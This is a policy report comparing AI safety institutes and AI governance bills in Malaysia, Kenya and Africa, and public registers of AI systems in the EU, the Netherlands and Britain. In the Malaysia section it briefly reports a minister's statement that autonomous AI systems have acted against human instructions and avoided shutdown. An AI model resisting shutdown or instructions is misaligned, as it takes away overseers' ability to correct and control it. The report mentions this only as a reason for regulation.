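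## Malaysia: an institute attached to a state-owned company

Malaysia began with a hub for its AI safety work, whereas India assigned safety projects before it had a hub to run them. On July 28, 2026, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a state-owned company ("Berhad" marks a limited company in Malaysia), and the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, or MY-AISafe, with it. The government is also drafting an AI law with enforcement powers, but it has not said that the institute will have any of those powers.

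### From a hosted office to a company

The company grew out of the National AI Office (NAIO). The cabinet approved the office on August 28, 2024, and Anwar launched it on December 12, according to Bernama, the national news agency. MyDIGITAL Corporation, which monitors Malaysia's digital economy plans for the Ministry of Digital, hosted the office for its first year and a half.

AI Malaysia describes NAIO as an "incubation office" and the company as its permanent successor. The company's six functions are strategy, carrying out the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030, governance, international partnerships, training, and the safety institute.

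The official list of functions puts the institute inside the company, although news reports of the launch disagreed about whether the national institute was the company itself or a separate body. In November the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, also told parliament that the government was developing the institute "under AI Malaysia", according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

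The word "developing" also matters because Gobind had spoken of the institute as already established seven weeks earlier. It probably exists on paper, with most of the work of building it still to be done. The company got a new chief executive, Arzumy Md Yusof, only on November 23, according to Astro Awani's *AI Malaysia lantik Arzumy Md Yusof sebagai Ketua Pegawai Eksekutif*. No director or headcount for the institute is public.

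### What the company form gains and loses

A ministry generally hires on civil service grades and pay scales and buys under treasury rules, while a company can negotiate salaries and sign contracts in its own name. AI Malaysia cites "greater operational agility" and the ability to attract specialised talent as advantages over the old office. Hiring is probably the strongest reason for using a company, since banks and technology firms want the same security engineers. But an institute inside a government department can also pay high salaries, as the British one does.

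MyDIGITAL put the development of Malaysia's AI law out to tender. Its *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill* required bidders to register and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the tender document. Tendering is a quick way to buy expertise, but the non-disclosure requirement kept the public from reading what the government wanted a contractor to do on the law.

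A company can also earn money, for example if a bank pays the institute to test its credit model. Such fees would make the institute less dependent on the annual budget but more dependent on the firms it tests. AI Malaysia has announced no such charges.

Parliament can still question the minister, and members did so several times in the autumn of 2026. But they have less direct access to information about a company's salaries and contracts than about a ministry's. How much less depends on the company's board, its auditors and its duty to publish. AI Malaysia's public explanation of how it differs from NAIO covers none of these.

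The more serious problem may be that the company's main job is to get more AI into use. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) calls it the nation's "core execution entity" for speeding up AI adoption in government, business and society, and presents the institute as a way to build public trust. If the institute found a serious fault in a chatbot that a ministry had just bought, publishing the result would lower trust, at least for a while, and the testers would be working for the company responsible for increasing adoption. The conflict is milder in Singapore, where the testers work in a university, and in South Korea, where they work in a research laboratory. Malaysia could reduce it by giving the institute's director the right to publish without the company's approval.

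### The institute's tasks

At the launch, the government made the institute responsible for safety assessments, testing, red-teaming and training. Its mandate also covers exchanging knowledge with local and foreign partners and supporting standards, risk management and compliance with regulations. GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute* describes its role as lending technical expertise to regulators and organisations, which is close to the Indian design. None of these descriptions mentions access to unreleased models.

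Several other bodies already work on standards. In March 2026 Gobind launched MY-AI Standards, a national platform for developing and applying them. CyberSecurity Malaysia, a government agency, built it with help from NAIO, the Department of Standards and SIRIM Berhad, a state-owned testing company, according to KPMG's *From capacity to capability* (2026). In late October Gobind described the institute, this platform and an AI code of ethics as technical support for the coming law, Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reported. The government hasn't explained how the institute and the other bodies will divide the work. One workable split would have the institute design the tests that show whether a system meets a standard, and leave the rest to the older bodies.

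Responsibility for incident reporting is also unsettled. On October 5 Gobind listed it among the institute's responsibilities, along with safety standards and risk assessments, according to Sada El-Balad, an Egyptian news site relaying Bernama. In November he told parliament that the AI Governance Bill would introduce the reporting mechanism. Both statements can be true if the law requires companies to report incidents and the institute analyses the reports. But the consultation paper on the Bill gives that work to a new authority.

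### Nearly RM15 million

Budget 2027, which Anwar presented on October 9, 2026, gives AI Malaysia Berhad a target of 200,000 workers with AI skills. According to The Rakyat Post, the company will get just under RM15 million (about US$3.6 million), meant to make AI in Malaysia safer and more ethical. The institute's share of that money is not public.

If the company spent the whole sum on training, it would have RM75, or about US$18, for each worker in the target, so other programmes will presumably do much of the teaching. Even if the institute received all the money, it would have about half of what Singapore's Digital Trust Centre gets in a year and one twenty-fourth of the British institute's annual funding.

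The allocation may also be a cut. Budget 2026 set aside RM18.1 million to strengthen NAIO, out of RM1.36 billion for the whole ministry, according to Business Today's *Malaysia targets AI nation status by 2030* (2025). The new allocation is about a sixth lower, for an organisation with a wider mandate. But the two amounts may not cover the same costs, and the company could have other income.

Malaysia's government plans to invest RM2 billion (US$486 million) in a "sovereign AI cloud", more than 130 times the company's allocation. The cloud would consist of data centres under Malaysian law and control, and would protect classified and personal data from foreign legal demands. The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* reported that the United States offered US$50 million towards the project in November 2026, nearly 14 times what the company will get. A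 large gap is to be expected, because data centres cost far more than staff. Still, the cloud could give the institute computing power that few small institutes can afford, if the government set some aside for testing.

### What the AI Governance Bill would require

Malaysia has no dedicated AI law. AI Malaysia's *AI Governance & Policy* lists existing acts that may apply, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and online safety. The national AI guidelines of 2024 are voluntary. In February 2026 the government planned to bring an AI governance bill to parliament that year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI Governance Bill to be tabled in Parliament this year* (2026). By October the date had moved to early 2027, as The Business Times' *Malaysia plans first AI law in 2027 as scrutiny intensifies* reported. The best guide to the bill's contents is still the consultation paper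 that NAIO issued on July 10, with three weeks for replies, but the final text may differ.

Summaries of the AI Governance Bill by two law firms, Baker McKenzie (*Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill*, 2026) and Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), agree on its main points. The bill would cover AI systems sold, developed or used in Malaysia, wherever the computers are. It would exempt personal use and systems used solely for defence or national security. It would place duties on developers, who shape what a system can do, and on deployers, who put it to use. A hospital that bought a diagnostic tool would be a deployer, and if it retrained the tool on its own patients' data, it would probably become a developer as well.

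The paper starts from four harms: death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty, and breach of any written law. It then sorts systems into three tiers.

| Tier | Which systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unacceptable risk | Developed or deployed with intent to cause harm | Prohibited |
| 2. High risk | No such intent, but a risk of harm | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
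| 3. Low risk | No foreseeable material harm | General principles and lighter compliance |

The developer's or deployer's intention separates the first two tiers. A system built in good faith would therefore be high-risk and legal, however severe the danger. The second tier is very wide, since almost any business software could help someone break some law. The authority would weigh how likely, severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm might be, and much would depend on the thresholds it set.

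Developers and deployers in every tier would have to give "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety, and responsible handling of data. According to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Introduce Statutory Duty Of Care For Implementing Parties* (2026), the deputy minister had promised a statutory duty of care in January, which sounds stronger. Neither law firm mentions a right for injured people to sue in its summary.

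Incident reports would cover failures, misuse and unexpected effects that cause harm or could have caused it. A company would describe what happened, the harm it foresees, what it did to contain the problem and, if known, the root cause. Members of the public could complain directly. Incident reporting may be the most valuable part of the Bill for a country with few testers, because the reports would show them which systems to examine first. Many reports would be trivial, though, unless the authority set a minimum level of seriousness.

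Gobind has also tied the Bill to more dramatic risks. In October he told parliament that the government knew of autonomous systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, and cited reports by Anthropic. The paper's four harms don't explicitly include loss of control, though Rahmat Lim & Partners describe the list as non-exhaustive.

#### Who would hold the powers

The paper proposes a Central AI Authority that would maintain the risk framework and support testing; investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risk; and help organisations comply, partly through "sandboxes" where they could try out systems under supervision. The authority could delegate powers to existing regulators, such as the central bank for finance.

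The authority's safety function overlaps almost entirely with the institute's tasks, but neither summary names the institute, or AI Malaysia, as the authority. Based on what the government has published, the institute has no legal powers now, and the Bill would not clearly give it any. Parliament could make the company the authority, which would then handle promotion, testing and enforcement. Or it could create a separate regulator and have the institute test systems for it. The second arrangement looks better, provided the regulator could demand access to a system and pass that access to the institute's testers.

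The law would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. The Malaysian law firm Edwin Lee & Partners told the government that it needed a mechanism for international cooperation to be enforced abroad, according to CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It*. South Korea requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative, but the summaries of the Malaysian paper mention no equivalent.

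### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

In January 2025 Gobind announced that Malaysia would lead the creation of an AI safety network for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) (Khoo, 2025, *How Malaysia could take the lead in ASEAN AI Safe*). MyDIGITAL's technology policy centre ran the feasibility study and consulted the other governments. At their Kuala Lumpur summit that October, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the network.

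The network is open to all 11 ASEAN members, including Singapore, which has a working institute, and Laos and Timor-Leste, which have far less money and fewer specialists. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) describes the network's job as supporting ASEAN's digital officials and its working group on AI governance, building members' capacity, and encouraging research and the adoption of safety practices. MyDIGITAL expects foreign governments, companies and universities to join some of this work. The article mentions no power to inspect AI systems or bind members.

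Progress since then has been slow. ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, had hoped the network would be formally established by early 2026, according to Malay Mail (2025). In January 2026, around a meeting of digital ministers in Hanoi, Gobind was still describing what the network would do, and Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) reported the plan for its secretariat. So far the network has a declaration, a host and a list of intentions, but there is no public record of a joint test, a budget or staff.

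Malaysia's institute could start with a modest joint project to test office agents. Singapore has published the tasks and software from its own test of these agents, and Malaysia, Indonesia, Brunei and Singapore all use Malay or the closely related Indonesian. Testers in the four countries could translate the tasks, run them on the models their banks and ministries already use, and share the cost. Malaysia's institute could do this before the Bill passes, because the models are commercially available and the work needs no legal powers.

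## Kenya and the proposal for one African institute

Kenya is the only African member of the International Network, and it joined without an institute of its own. It did not sign the Seoul statement of May 2024 but was a founding member when the network first met that November. Two years later, a draft government policy proposes a Kenya AI Safety Institute, and a separate Senate bill would create a regulator that also tests AI systems. Neither body exists yet. Meanwhile, a group of researchers has argued for a single institute to serve all of Africa.

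### Who acts for Kenya

At least three parts of the Kenyan government work on AI safety. The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy leads the draft policy and took public comments until August 4, 2026, according to its *Call for Comments* (2026). Philip Thigo, the special envoy on technology, said in September that Kenya was working with other countries on an AI safety declaration. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported that these countries include Australia and the United Kingdom, and that the talks on the declaration have paid particular attention to children.

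The foreign ministry signed a separate declaration with Anthropic on September 22. It covers skills, research, public services and "AI safety and evaluation", according to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*. The two sides announced no money or timetable for it (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*).

It is unclear which of these offices represents Kenya in the network, and none of them is a testing body. Kenya has taken part in the network's joint tests, including some in Kiswahili. But a country needs permanent staff to design such tests, repeat them on new models and follow up on the results at home.

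### The institute in the draft policy

The draft policy describes the Kenya AI Safety Institute as an independent technical centre for testing models, red-teaming, benchmarking and tracking incidents, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. Ogada (2026) reported in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* that the institute would also check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before organisations deploy them widely. Neither article mentions a budget, host or headcount.

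Checking systems before wide deployment would require a legal power to delay a release, or at least to demand access, which a policy can't grant. The draft creates no binding obligations, according to Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans. The government plans a later AI Governance Act that would give the safeguards legal force and set up a National AI and Other Emerging Technologies Council to coordinate ministries and regulators.

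In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026), a member of the technical committee developing the policy, discusses what such institutes should test. She separates the risks of a model's own abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, from those that arise when an institution uses a system, such as credit scoring that excludes informal workers or medical translation that fails in a language nobody tested. A model that passes every test in London could still cause harms of the second kind in Kenya.

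Orembo's argument also suits a new institute in practice, because Kenya has much more authority over a Nairobi bank than over a developer in California. Its testers could more easily get access to the bank's credit-scoring system than to an unreleased model. The argument's weakness is that some dangers come from the model itself, such as AI-assisted hacking, to which a Kenyan bank is as exposed as a British one. Orembo accepts that those concerns are legitimate. Kenya would probably have to rely on its partners in the network to test for such dangers.

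Staff and money may be harder to find than a mandate. CIPESA, a digital policy group for East and Southern Africa, warned in its response to Kenya's draft AI policy that many Kenyan institutions are already short of resources, and it questioned how independent the proposed council would be (Kambua, 2026, *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy*). It wants the council to have explicit powers to audit, obtain information and enforce the rules, and to report directly to Parliament.

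### What the Senate bill would do

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, unlike the policy, would combine testing and enforcement in one office. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), an explanatory summary without official legal status, describes an independent Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner that would assess risks, audit AI systems before and after release, investigate complaints and run "sandboxes" for supervised trials. It could also inspect premises, systems and records, summon witnesses, demand information from providers and impose fines, all powers that the British institute lacks.

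The University of Nairobi (2026) called the office's independence the bill's most important structural contribution. The appointment process supports that view. The Public Service Commission would interview candidates in an open competition and send three names to the president, whose choice would need Parliament's approval. The removal process protects independence less, because the president could dismiss the commissioner for incompetence, among other grounds, on the recommendation of the Cabinet Secretary, the minister in charge. A commissioner who had just criticised a government system might reasonably fear dismissal.

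The commissioner would sort AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. High-risk systems include those used in health care, education, farming, finance, security, employment and public administration. An app that diagnoses crop disease might therefore face the same duties as a hospital's diagnostic software. The law firm Oraro quotes a definition that leaves the details to later regulations, so it is hard to judge how widely the bill would apply.

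Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment, and act on what they found. They would also have to keep documentation and datasets, secure the system against attack and make its decisions explainable. If a system affected jobs, the provider would have to assess how many people it might displace and help retrain them.

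The bill would create a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use. The digest does not list what each entry would contain, and a register with only names and owners would be of little use to someone refused a loan by one of these systems. The digest also describes no way to accredit outside auditors, because the commissioner's office would do the audits itself. The draft policy, however, would rely on independent audits of high-risk systems, so the government would eventually have to decide who is qualified to do them.

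The heaviest penalty, for offences such as deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment, would be a fine of 5 million shillings (about US$39,000), two years in prison, or both. Company directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty. The maximum fine is roughly twice South Korea's but would be trivial for a large foreign developer. The threat of prison would matter most to people who live and work in Kenya.

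The office would get its money from the National Assembly, grants and gifts, and funds it received in the course of its work. The digest gives no amount and mentions no limit on who could make a gift, which would matter if an AI company offered one.

The bill and the policy would set up different institutions, and neither is law.

| | Senate bill | Government's draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main body | Office of the AI Commissioner | National council |
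| Who tests systems | The commissioner's office | The Kenya AI Safety Institute and independent auditors |
| Public register | High-risk systems, including those of county governments | AI systems that public bodies have deployed |
| Penalties | Up to 5 million shillings and two years in prison | None without further legislation |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Committee has advised the Senate not to proceed | Draft, after public comment |

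### A bill that is close to failing

The bill had its first reading on April 2, 2026. The Senate's technology committee was due to report by May 2 but presented its report on October 7, recommending that the Senate not proceed. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young industry of small companies. The committee also objected to the timing, since many public submissions called the bill premature without a national policy to build on. Ngugi also describes a separate AI Authority and fines based on turnover, neither of which appears in Parliament's digest.

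The committee's recommendation does not by itself end the bill. Senators were due to take up the second reading on November 26, but the Senate had published no outcome by December 1, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, an iAfrica report. In November the High Court gave the government and Parliament until May 13, 2027, to finalise a legal and policy framework for AI, which makes it harder to leave both proposals in draft.

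The committee's concern about cost is reasonable. Schwab and colleagues judged the duties that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting for providers to be among the most demanding in their sample of twenty jurisdictions. They also scored each jurisdiction on its economy, computing infrastructure, AI governance and other strengths. Kenya came last with 3.42 and France first with 8.15. A country with few testers would struggle to check hundreds of risk assessments a year. But shelving the bill would also leave the planned institute without the inspection powers it would need, which cost little to put into a law.

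Kenya has no dedicated AI law yet. The Data Protection Act of 2019 covers some automated decisions, and individual regulators are filling other gaps. The Media Council requires disclosure of AI-assisted editorial content, and the central bank has drafted guidelines that ask banks to consider bias and whether they can explain an AI system's decisions.

### The case for one institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a continental institute. It found no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere in Africa, including South Africa, Nigeria, Rwanda and Ghana. Only 26.8% of the African states with available measurements showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

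National plans have moved slowly since then. In April 2026, South Africa published a draft AI policy for comment, which its communications department called a "work-in-progress" (UCT Libraries, *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, 2026). Eswatini launched an AI standards centre in October 2026, partly to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). A standards centre could help firms check their products, but its purpose is narrower than a safety institute's.

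The institute is one of five actions that Segun and colleagues propose. The others are a policy that puts the rights of the most vulnerable people first, public education about AI, an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, and an early warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. The institute would naturally take on the benchmarks and the warning system. Its staff could come partly from universities, as in India. Segun's group includes researchers at the University of Cape Town and Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana.

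Segun and colleagues give several examples of harms that testers elsewhere might miss. During the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, Meta's automated moderation failed to flag hate speech and violent content. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing a presidential election in Ghana. They also cite an American study in which facial recognition software made errors on 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. The systems in that study were not built in Africa, so the figures don't show how accurate the software used by African police forces is, but they are a reason to test it.

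The best argument for sharing the work is the need to test in many languages. Singapore and South Korea's test of office agents took each team 360 runs. The same test in 25 languages would take 9,000. Most runs last minutes, so computing would be affordable. But if people checked a tenth of the results, as reviewers did in an earlier round of that test, they would read 900 transcripts in 25 languages. Few national institutes could employ reviewers for all of those languages. Many of the languages also cross borders (Hausa is widely spoken in both Nigeria and Niger), so several governments could use the same benchmark if it were good.

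### Host, budget and authority

The African Medicines Agency, which is meant to coordinate the regulation of medicines, gives some idea of how long the African Union's 55 member states might take to agree. The agency needed a treaty, which the union adopted in February 2019 and which came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries had ratified it. Member states chose Rwanda as the host in 2022, and the agency got its first director-general only in 2025. At that pace, an AI institute agreed in early 2027 would get its first director in 2033.

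Africa CDC, the union's public health agency, started much faster. The heads of state adopted its statute in January 2016, without waiting for national ratifications, and it opened a year later. It has five regional centres, in Egypt, Gabon, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia, which eases disputes over location. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa also made creating the agency urgent, and African governments have not yet faced a comparable shock from AI.

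An AI institute that only tested systems and gave advice could follow the Africa CDC route. It would have no power to demand access to a bank's software in Lagos or Nairobi, so national regulators would have to do that and act on the results. Countries would therefore still need their own laws, but each would not have to hire a full team of testers.

Money would be a harder problem. If every member state paid US$50,000 a year, the institute would have US$2.75 million, a little over a third of the annual grant to Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. Foreign donors could add to that, but the institute would lose some independence. China built Africa CDC's headquarters near Addis Ababa, and Segun and colleagues mention a 2020 report alleging that China had eavesdropped on the African Union's headquarters in the city, which China denied. An institute that tested both American and Chinese models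 should not depend on either country for its building or its computers.

Segun and colleagues mention an earlier call for a smaller option, a regional AI safety taskforce under the African AI Council. It could probably start work before the union had settled on a host for a full institute. Kenya would be a plausible base, since it has the network seat and one of Africa CDC's regional centres. Its planned national institute could also serve its neighbours if they helped pay for it and had a say in what it tested. South Africa and Nigeria, which have larger economies and their own AI plans, might want that role.

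## European registers of AI systems: what the law asks for and what has been disclosed

European governments have worked for several years on both kinds of public register proposed in Kenya, and have found filling the registers much harder than announcing them.

A register of public use lists the systems that ministries, agencies and local councils run, and those bodies write the entries. Someone whose benefit claim an office has flagged for investigation could check it to see whether an algorithm played a part. A market register lists the systems that companies sell, with entries written by the companies. It is more useful to regulators, buyers and testers, who need to know what is on sale and who is responsible for it. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom have registers of public use. The EU is building a market register that will also list some public uses.

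### The EU database

Like Malaysia's planned bill, the AI Act distinguishes the providers of an AI system from its deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this year's amendments kept both definitions.

*Article 49*, in the European Commission's annotated edition of the Act, sets out who must register. Its rules apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. A provider must register itself and its system before putting the system on the market, even if it has concluded that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because the system only does a preparatory task. Public bodies must register each high-risk system they use.

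The fields come from the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. Entries for police, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section with fewer fields.

| Who registers | Main fields | What the closed section leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contacts, system name, purpose, basic description of data and logic, status, any certificate, countries, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Data and logic, certificate, declaration, instructions |
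| Provider that judged its system not high-risk | Contacts, system name, purpose, exemption relied on, status | Exemption relied on |
| Public body using a high-risk system | Contacts, link to the provider's entry, summaries of the fundamental rights and data protection assessments | Both summaries |

Only the Commission and certain national authorities can see the closed section. The public gets no information about these uses, not even a count. The closed section also omits the rights assessment, which is the document most likely to reveal a problem with a police system, so the authorities would have to ask for it separately.

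The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the rest of the database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, posted on what appears to be a trial version of the site, describes how providers register systems. A provider proves its identity and registers once, then fills in a form for each system and attaches the instructions and the declaration of conformity, its signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. Systems that use biometrics, such as face recognition, may also need a certificate from an approved outside assessor.

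#### Gaps in the design

A bank doesn't have to register the credit-scoring system it buys, because the duty on deployers covers only public bodies and those acting for them. A person refused a loan could find out from the register that the product exists, but not that her bank uses it. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), invites other deployers to register voluntarily, but few banks seem likely to do so. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and most people will find that notice more useful than a database entry.

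The EU database also leaves out AI that counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift. AI used as a safety component in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure goes into national registers instead.

The database also has no entries for frontier models, and no field for the general-purpose model a product is built on. If a safety institute in Singapore or London found a serious fault in a model, it could not use the database to list the hiring and credit products that depend on that model unless such a field were added.

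The database could still help countries that have no register. The Act applies to companies based outside the EU if they sell there, so an Indian or Brazilian provider must register too. A regulator in Nairobi could look up a product that a local firm wants to buy and read its stated purpose and instructions for free. However, the provider would have written the entry itself, and nobody would have tested the system in Kiswahili.

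#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, nearly removed part of the database. The Commission had proposed to drop registration for systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk. It argued in a January presentation, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), that this would cut companies' costs while "strong safeguards" stayed in place. Providers would still have to document their reasoning, but would no longer risk a penalty for failing to register an exempt system.

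The proposal failed, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reported, and the duty remains. The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but deletes two fields: the countries where the system is on sale and the provider's short summary of why it considers the system not high-risk. A provider must name the exemption it relies on but need not explain in the register why it applies. National authorities, but not the public, can request the full reasoning.

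Keeping the duty to register was the right decision. A company that wants to avoid the high-risk rules has a reason to classify its product as not high-risk, and without an entry in the register, a regulator might never learn that the product existed. Removing the summary is a loss, though, because a journalist or a competitor could have spotted a weak argument in it.

The Omnibus also postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty is in Section 5. Read literally, the Act has required companies to register since August 2026, although the rules that define a high-risk system don't yet apply. In practice, there will probably be little to register before December 2027.

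Even then the list will be incomplete. A company that put a hiring tool on sale before that date can keep selling the same model without new obligations, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to comply, but products sold only to private firms have no such deadline, so some older ones may never enter the database.

### The Dutch Algorithm Register

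The Netherlands started its Algorithm Register in 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. The register covers algorithms in general, including simple ones that few people would call AI. One entry describes a decision tree that the health inspectorate uses to choose which new care providers to look at first. The entry lists the type of algorithm ("impactful"), the kind of impact assessment carried out, the status ("in use") and the date of the last change.

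To produce an entry, a public body first lists its algorithms and sorts them. Category A contains high-risk AI systems as the AI Act defines them, and category B contains other algorithms that significantly affect people. Staff then write, check and publish a description, as the infrastructure ministry explained to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

The number of entries has grown quickly. The first two figures in the table come from Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024), the third from a government letter of September 2025, and the rest from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

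| Date | Published entries |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 |
| Mid-February 2024 | 291 |
| January 1, 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| December 2025 | 1,306 |
| June 5, 2026 | 1,450 |

No law requires registration. The *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) answered members of the Tweede Kamer who had asked whether it should become a legal duty. The state secretary, Eddie van Marum, thought it was too early for that and preferred auditable standards and agreements between government bodies. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Those promises seem to have had some effect, since public bodies added about 54 entries a month between July and December 2025 and about 27 a month over the next five months.

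#### How complete is it?

In December 2024 a group of civil society organisations estimated that 2% of the government's impactful algorithms were in the register. Open State Foundation's *Maatschappelijke partners presenteren 5 sterren-model* (2024) also reported that the ministries together had supplied 4% of the entries. The register had about 675 entries at the time, so the 2% estimate implies a total of more than 30,000 impactful algorithms. If that total were right and had not grown since, the register would still hold less than 5% of them.

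The Netherlands Court of Audit had made a more careful count two months earlier, covering only AI systems in central government. It found 433, of which 5% were in the register.

Disclosure looks much better when measured against official inventories. According to a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published 35 entries, and customs had published all 48 of its own. The justice and asylum ministries told the Tweede Kamer that they had 32 systems to publish. These bodies are among those most likely to use algorithms, and their combined total of 164 is hard to reconcile with a national total of 30,000, even allowing for hundreds of municipalities and other bodies.

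Much of the difference must come from what counts as "impactful", which each organisation decides for itself when it makes its inventory. Customs' record is complete when measured against a list that customs drew up itself. A list drawn up by someone else would be a more useful check. Van Marum asked the government's internal auditor to examine the quality and completeness of the entries, and this could provide an outside check if the auditor also looks for algorithms that agencies left out.

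The municipal figures show the same problem. In June 2026 Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45, The Hague 43 and Rotterdam 28. Maastricht had joined the register but published nothing, and Gouda had not joined. Asten, a town of about 17,000 people, had 13 entries, while Breda, roughly ten times larger, had two. Asten is unlikely to use more algorithms than Breda. Residents cannot tell whether a low count means that a council uses few algorithms or that it has not yet described them.

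### The British recording standard

The UK government published the first version of its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, and public bodies use it to write records that appear on a central website. The first part of each record is a short, plain description of the tool and why the organisation uses it. The second, more technical part covers the owner and any supplier, the tool's place in the decision and the role of human staff, the model and its data, and the risks and impact assessments. This is more than the EU asks of a public body, particularly on how officials use a system's output.

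The standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government required central departments to follow it for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. This requirement is government policy and is not set out in statute.

Departments were slow to comply. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the rule was announced, and that the UK register held nine records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted 33 by January 2025. The Dutch register had about 20 times as many entries at the time, although it also covers municipalities and simpler algorithms.

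Public Law Project, a legal charity, had already built its own register from freedom of information requests and other public sources. It opened in February 2023 with more than 40 automated tools, several times as many as the government had disclosed. A good freedom of information law can reveal some of the same information as an official register, which may help countries that can't afford much of one.

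The British and Dutch cases suggest that a rule without a deadline or a penalty achieves little by itself. Dutch entries rose fastest when parliament was asking each ministry for a date and a number. British departments began to publish after the press counted their records.

### Who uses the registers

There is much weaker evidence that people use the registers than that organisations publish in them. Van Marum's letter describes the Dutch register as aimed mainly at citizens, with a growing role for public bodies, regulators and researchers. The letter gives no visitor numbers and no example of an entry that led to a correction or a legal challenge. The dashboard's monthly figures cover organisations and entries but not readers.

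The best-documented readers are people who check the registers for gaps, such as members of parliament, auditors, journalists and campaigners. They have used those gaps to put pressure on governments, which is not the use ministers had in mind. A person harmed by a decision has to suspect that an algorithm was involved, know that a register exists and recognise the right entry. Including a link to the entry in the decision letter would remove all three obstacles at little cost.

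Reliable figures for the work of registering a system are also hard to find. The Dutch social affairs ministry warned that registration needs IT staff, who are scarce and are also needed to modernise old systems. The hours must vary a lot between a simple decision tree and a bought-in system whose supplier is slow to answer questions. Most of the effort probably goes into the inventory and the impact assessment, which a careful organisation ought to do anyway. Governments could measure the work by asking staff to record their time on a few dozen entries.

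### Objections and replies

Some critics expect registers to become a box-ticking exercise, in which officials publish bland descriptions and carry on as before. Open State Foundation's findings partly support this view, as public bodies treated transparency as a risk and looked to each other for leadership. But it also found that they lacked knowledge of their own algorithms and control over them. A register at least forces them to list these systems, and a minister can't fix or switch off a system that nobody in the ministry knows about. This internal benefit doesn't depend on anyone visiting the website, and it may turn out to be larger than the public one.

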